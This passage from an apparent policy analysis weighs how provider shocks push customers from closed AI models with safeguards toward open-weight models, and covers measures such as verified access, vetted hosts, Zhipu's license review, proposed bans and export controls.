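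The calculation also assumes that harmful customers are no more likely to leave than anyone else. This is reasonable for an outage, which affects everyone, but doubtful for a new safety filter, which mostly affects people whose requests it blocks. If 30% of the 1,000 harmful customers left while everyone else still left at a rate of 2%, the result would rise from 10 to 150 (1,000 × 0.3 × 0.5). Total departures would rise only from 20,000 to 20,280, which would hardly show in market-share figures.

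Displacement should not include people who intend harm and would have used an open-weight model anyway. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker had never been a closed provider's customer, no shock at a provider contributed to their use of that model.

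The estimate also gives every harmful user the same weight. One person who breaks into a bank can do more damage than thousands who write spam, so even a very small share of risky users could matter if it included people able to do serious damage.

### Keeping customers under safeguards through a shock

Keeping an older model available is the simplest measure. It worked for many developers in June 2026, when those who kept labeling their Claude work mostly went back to Opus 4.8. It helps specialists less if they need capabilities only the newest model has, and it fails if a government order covers everything a provider sells.

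Long notice makes a standby model less necessary and gives the customer time to compare safeguards. A company that has to replace a model within days will probably test whether the new one gives good answers and leave logging for later. With two months, it can also set up filters, decide who gets access and ask a host how it handles misuse. A provider that withdraws a model because of a newly found danger can't give long notice, because attackers could exploit the danger in the meantime.

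Verified access separates legitimate specialists, the customers who matter most in the estimate, from the harmful users blocked by the same filter. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organizations to register before using their most capable models for security work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Zhipu limited GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners for two weeks and then released it to everyone. Registration lasts longer than that restriction did, but it is slow in an emergency, and Hugging Face needed help within hours. Providers could approve incident-response teams in advance.

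Vetted hosts would keep some protection for customers who want cheap open-weight models without building their own safeguards. Malicious users would avoid such hosts, so vetting would mainly help with honest companies and careless ones. Large American companies could set standards for hosts. Gillin reports that Nvidia, for example, paid nearly $13 billion in September for Hugging Face, which holds more than three million models.

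Zhipu now requires some hosts to pass a security review, but the requirement seems badly aimed as a safety measure. According to Tunguz, the license released with the full GLM-5.3 model in late August requires the review before commercial use by any company that sells access to models and has more than $10 billion in revenue over any 12 months. That includes Amazon and Microsoft, which already have large security teams. Smaller hosts, some of which probably do much less monitoring, don't need a review, and neither does someone who downloads the model for private use. If the review discourages the biggest cloud providers from offering the model, it could send customers to hosts that monitor them less.

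The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has an ordinary open license without this condition. Tunguz sees the revenue threshold as partly a business strategy in which developers experiment freely and large hosts eventually pay. The House committees also see new license terms as the start of an effort to make money from customers who now depend on Chinese models.

### Bans, testing and export controls

In July 2026, the release of Kimi K3 set off a dispute in Washington over whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying American models on a large scale through distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were possible responses.

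Much of the industry objected to a ban. Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, signed a letter on July 24 defending open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined that weekend. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, noted that Anthropic was the only major lab that had not signed, and that it had made a similar argument on its own behalf six weeks earlier, when the government suspended Fable 5.

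Anthropic's position was closer to the letter than its silence had suggested. Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never called for a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good", as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports. He wanted limits on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. Anthropic would gain commercially from the first two. The tests would apply to Anthropic as well, but they would matter more for open-weight models, because a developer that has published a model's parameters can't fix or withdraw every copy if the model turns out to be dangerous, as a closed provider can.

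Uren opposes a ban because American companies have good reasons to use these models, and the Hugging Face case is his main example. A ban would also be hard to enforce on private servers, where control is weakest and existing copies would keep working. American hosts would have to comply, even though they can still watch for misuse. However, a ban would keep more of law-abiding companies' work under a provider's safeguards, because it would make it harder for them to leave closed models after the next shock. It would also make them more dependent on a few suppliers.

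Adding Chinese labs to the Entity List might restrict American use of their models less than either side expected. SiliconANGLE writes that a listing would have effectively kept American companies from using the models without a license. But the House committees note that Zhipu is already on the list, and American companies have used its GLM models widely. The list mainly controls what Americans supply to a foreign company, and downloading a free model doesn't obviously supply the company with anything.

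China may limit the flow of new models. In July, Uren cited reports that Beijing was considering export controls on new open-weight models. He thought Beijing would grow uncomfortable with releasing increasingly capable hacking tools to everyone, including its own citizens. The House committees' November report also says that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

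The effect would depend on what Beijing restricted. If it stopped downloads of future models but let foreign customers use them through Chinese companies' own services, those companies could monitor the work, patch the model and withdraw it. Customers would again be under centralized safeguards, but they would also be exposed to a provider shock in Beijing. New controls would not affect GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters are already public.
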